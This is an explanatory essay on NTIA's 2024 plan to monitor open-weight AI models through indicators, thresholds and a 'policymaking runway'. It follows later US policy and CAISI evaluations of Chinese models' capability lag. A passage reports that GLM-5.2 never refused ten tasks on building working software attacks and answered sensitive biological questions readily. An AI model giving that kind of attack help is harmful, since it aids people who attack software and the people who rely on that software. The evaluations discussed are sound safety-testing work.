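NTIA asked the government to collect evidence about open-weight models, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a risk crossed one. The government has carried out part of this plan. It has tested several Chinese open-weight models and measured how far they trail the best American ones, but it does not appear to have published any thresholds.

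### The three steps

To gather evidence, NTIA wanted the government to standardize methods for auditing AI models and to require audits where it had the legal power (pages 41–42). The government would also do its own research, fund outside researchers and help them get access to some closed models. It would set criteria for which models should be tested before their developers published the weights, and make the results public as far as possible.

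NTIA also wanted officials to keep a list of risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, they would choose one or more indicators to watch, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses. Indicators could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings, or social, such as how many people use a system or how easily someone can buy a dangerous material.

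Officials who set a threshold in advance have to decide how much risk is too much before any particular company's model is at stake. A threshold would also have made NTIA's general standard more precise, since "substantially outweigh" contains no number.

Officials would evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with the thresholds and measuring the gap between closed and open models. NTIA wanted the government to hire social scientists and lawyers for this work, as well as technical specialists.

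If a risk crossed its threshold, the government could restrict access to the model. It could ban the model's release altogether, or let the public use it only through a hosted service. It could also make hosting platforms keep restricted weights off their sites. NTIA thought existing export law might allow some of this, but did not examine the legal questions in detail. In many cases, it expected other measures to work better, such as controls on physical materials or better filters for deceptive emails.

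Much of the recommendation was to build the capacity for this work, which NTIA admitted the government lacked for many of the risks (p. 40). So in July 2024, the advice not to restrict open models could take effect immediately, but much of the monitoring meant to accompany it did not yet exist.

### Leading indicators and the policymaking runway

A leading indicator is something officials can measure now to help predict what open-weight models will be able to do later. NTIA's main example was the ability of the best closed models, because open models have tended to catch up with them. Its plan for open models therefore included audits of closed ones.

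NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time open models take to catch up with closed ones (p. 43). This time matters because nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction has to come before the capability it targets appears in an open model.

Suppose open models match a new capability eight months after it first appears in a closed model. If officials need three months to discover the capability and six more to bring a restriction into force, they finish a month too late. They could have acted in time by testing faster or preparing the rule beforehand. The thresholds and planned responses were meant to make that possible. NTIA's review took 160 days from the announcement of the consultation to publication, and it produced only advice.

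Monitoring closed models gives no warning of a capability that appears first in an open model. This could happen with specialized tools, such as those for biological design, whose developers often publish the weights. NTIA acknowledged that closed models were not the only leading indicator and suggested also tracking how quickly open and closed models were improving relative to each other.

### The example in the appendix

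NTIA's appendix applies the method to one risk, that AI models let more people make a weapon. NTIA meant the example to show how officials might reach a decision "rather than suggest specific mitigation strategies and thresholds" (p. 49), and left those to experts on each risk.

The example has two indicators. One is how much expertise a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and the other is how hard it is to get the materials. The grid on page 50 gives possible responses for each combination:

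| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
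| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

"Models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models for certain classes of model. "Materials" means restricting specific materials. "Fine-tuning" means placing security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with certain kinds of data, such as biological data.

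Suppose someone with a specialized master's degree could use a model to make a weapon and buy the materials from a specialty supplier with no legal restrictions. The government should then consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it required both buyers and sellers of the materials to have licenses, the case would move to the bottom row, where the entry is "do nothing". But if a later model let a hobbyist make the same weapon, the only remaining option would be to restrict models, because the materials would already be heavily regulated.

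Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 combinations, which shows that NTIA took restrictions seriously enough to work out when they might make sense. The entries are only illustrations, so the count is not a forecast of how often NTIA would have wanted restrictions.

The grid has no place to record how much the model helps, although NTIA wrote that experts should consider the additional assistance a model provides. A usable version would need to include this, because a chemist with a doctorate might be able to make the weapon without AI, in which case restricting the model would achieve little.

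### Federal policy from 2025

In January 2025, shortly before the Biden administration left office, the Commerce Department issued an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The department judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks. Less than six months earlier, NTIA, an agency of the same department, had declined to make that judgment.

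The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies would have had to start complying.

President Trump had already revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20. The order had told the Commerce Department to make developers of dual-use foundation models report the results of their safety tests, so revoking it removed one source of the evidence NTIA wanted. It did not cancel any duty to follow NTIA's recommendations, which were only advice.

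The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan supported open models more strongly than NTIA had. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It gave NTIA the new job of helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt them.

The plan also called for evaluations. NTIA had expected much of the testing to come from the US AI Safety Institute, which the administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to CAISI, the Action Plan directs it to study advanced Chinese models and publish the results, and to assess the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and possible security flaws and foreign influence. These instructions are mainly about rivalry with other countries, whereas NTIA had wanted the government to monitor open models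 from any country.

### What CAISI has tested

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It next tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though still behind the leading American ones.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026, comes closest to measuring NTIA's runway. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier.

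CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model gets a capability level θ and each task a difficulty level δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability. A model whose level equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI fitted the levels to the test results, giving each of the five subjects equal weight. The earlier American model closest to DeepSeek's level was OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months before.

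On the scale CAISI used to report these levels, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. At a difficulty where DeepSeek solves half the tasks, GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93%.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that were not public, which are harder for a developer to train a model for. But DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to the best American models in mathematics and far behind them in cybersecurity, so a single figure for the lag can be misleading about a particular danger.

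In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* found that GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. It was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It therefore trailed closed models by about six months overall but only about four in cybersecurity.

CAISI also examined GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI did not test a version with the safeguards removed, and described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

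The assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closest to the pre-release testing that NTIA had recommended. UK AISI and CAISI published it on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the most serious result was running code of the model's choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best models did it on an average of 20 flaws.

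These evaluations have given the government much better evidence than NTIA had in 2024, but they are not quite the monitoring NTIA proposed. CAISI's estimates compare American models with Chinese ones, which is a good substitute for comparing closed models with open ones only while the best Chinese models are open-weight. The estimates also measure what the models can do, and reveal little about how much harm people are doing with them.

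### How long the runway is now

Open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones, according to the latest estimate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

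The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It has grown since then because no better open-weight model has appeared. The lag at release is more useful for policy, because the chance to keep the capability out of open models ends then. The capability may have existed for longer than 64 days by that point, if companies had private models that reached the same score earlier. The government would have that extra time only if it could test models before their public release.

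It is less clear that open-weight models' lag has shrunk since NTIA wrote its report. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, a week before the report. Two later models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, were 130 and 95 days behind.

The UK's AISI estimated in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index from the research organization Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that figure in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23, about two months after GLM-5.3 came out, so the lag at release may have been shorter.

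The runway may be short partly because some developers of open models learn from closed ones. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. The agencies wrote that this significantly shortens the companies' development time. If so, the government could lengthen the runway by helping American companies block distillation, without restricting anyone's weights.

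### China's lead in open models

NTIA wrote on page 20 that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models developed in other countries. It hoped that other countries would adopt the American models instead of ones from rival states.

The position has since reversed. Raschka ranks Amazon's Ergo as the leading American open-weight model, with 323 points. On December 3 it was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. In a November report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already used Chinese models widely, and that much of this use was hard to track. It also found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. Amazon published Ergo's weights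 eleven days after the report, which may narrow the gap in performance.

In 2024 the United States could have restricted many of the leading open models by itself, but a restriction on American weights today would not affect the most capable ones. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right points.

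### Thresholds and restrictions

The government has come closest to NTIA's plan in measuring capabilities, but has done much less to decide how it would respond to them. CAISI's evaluations include scores and comparisons, but none includes a score at which the government should act. Officials may have thresholds they have not disclosed. In August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish the framework for its voluntary safety review of new frontier models, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

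The review also reportedly exempted open-weight models made by American companies, although NTIA had recommended testing some open models before release. The exemption removes scrutiny from the releases that are hardest to correct, though it makes sense as a way to help American developers compete with Chinese ones. Z.ai itself decided to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

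The lack of public thresholds makes new evidence hard to act on. The House committees cited reports that an attacker had breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the fall of 2026, using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. They also cited an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. The American developer that reported the finding competes with Z.ai, and the South Korean attack does not prove that the attacker needed an open-weight model. But under NTIA's plan, officials would already have decided what kind of evidence warranted a response.

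By October 2026 the government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026) describes a narrower approach in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, combining bans on government purchases, technical defenses against distillation, and support for American competitors. In November, the House committees recommended, among other steps, building an American alternative and finding out where Chinese models were already in use. On December 2, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance was asking lawmakers to keep the models available, partly because they lower the cost of AI.
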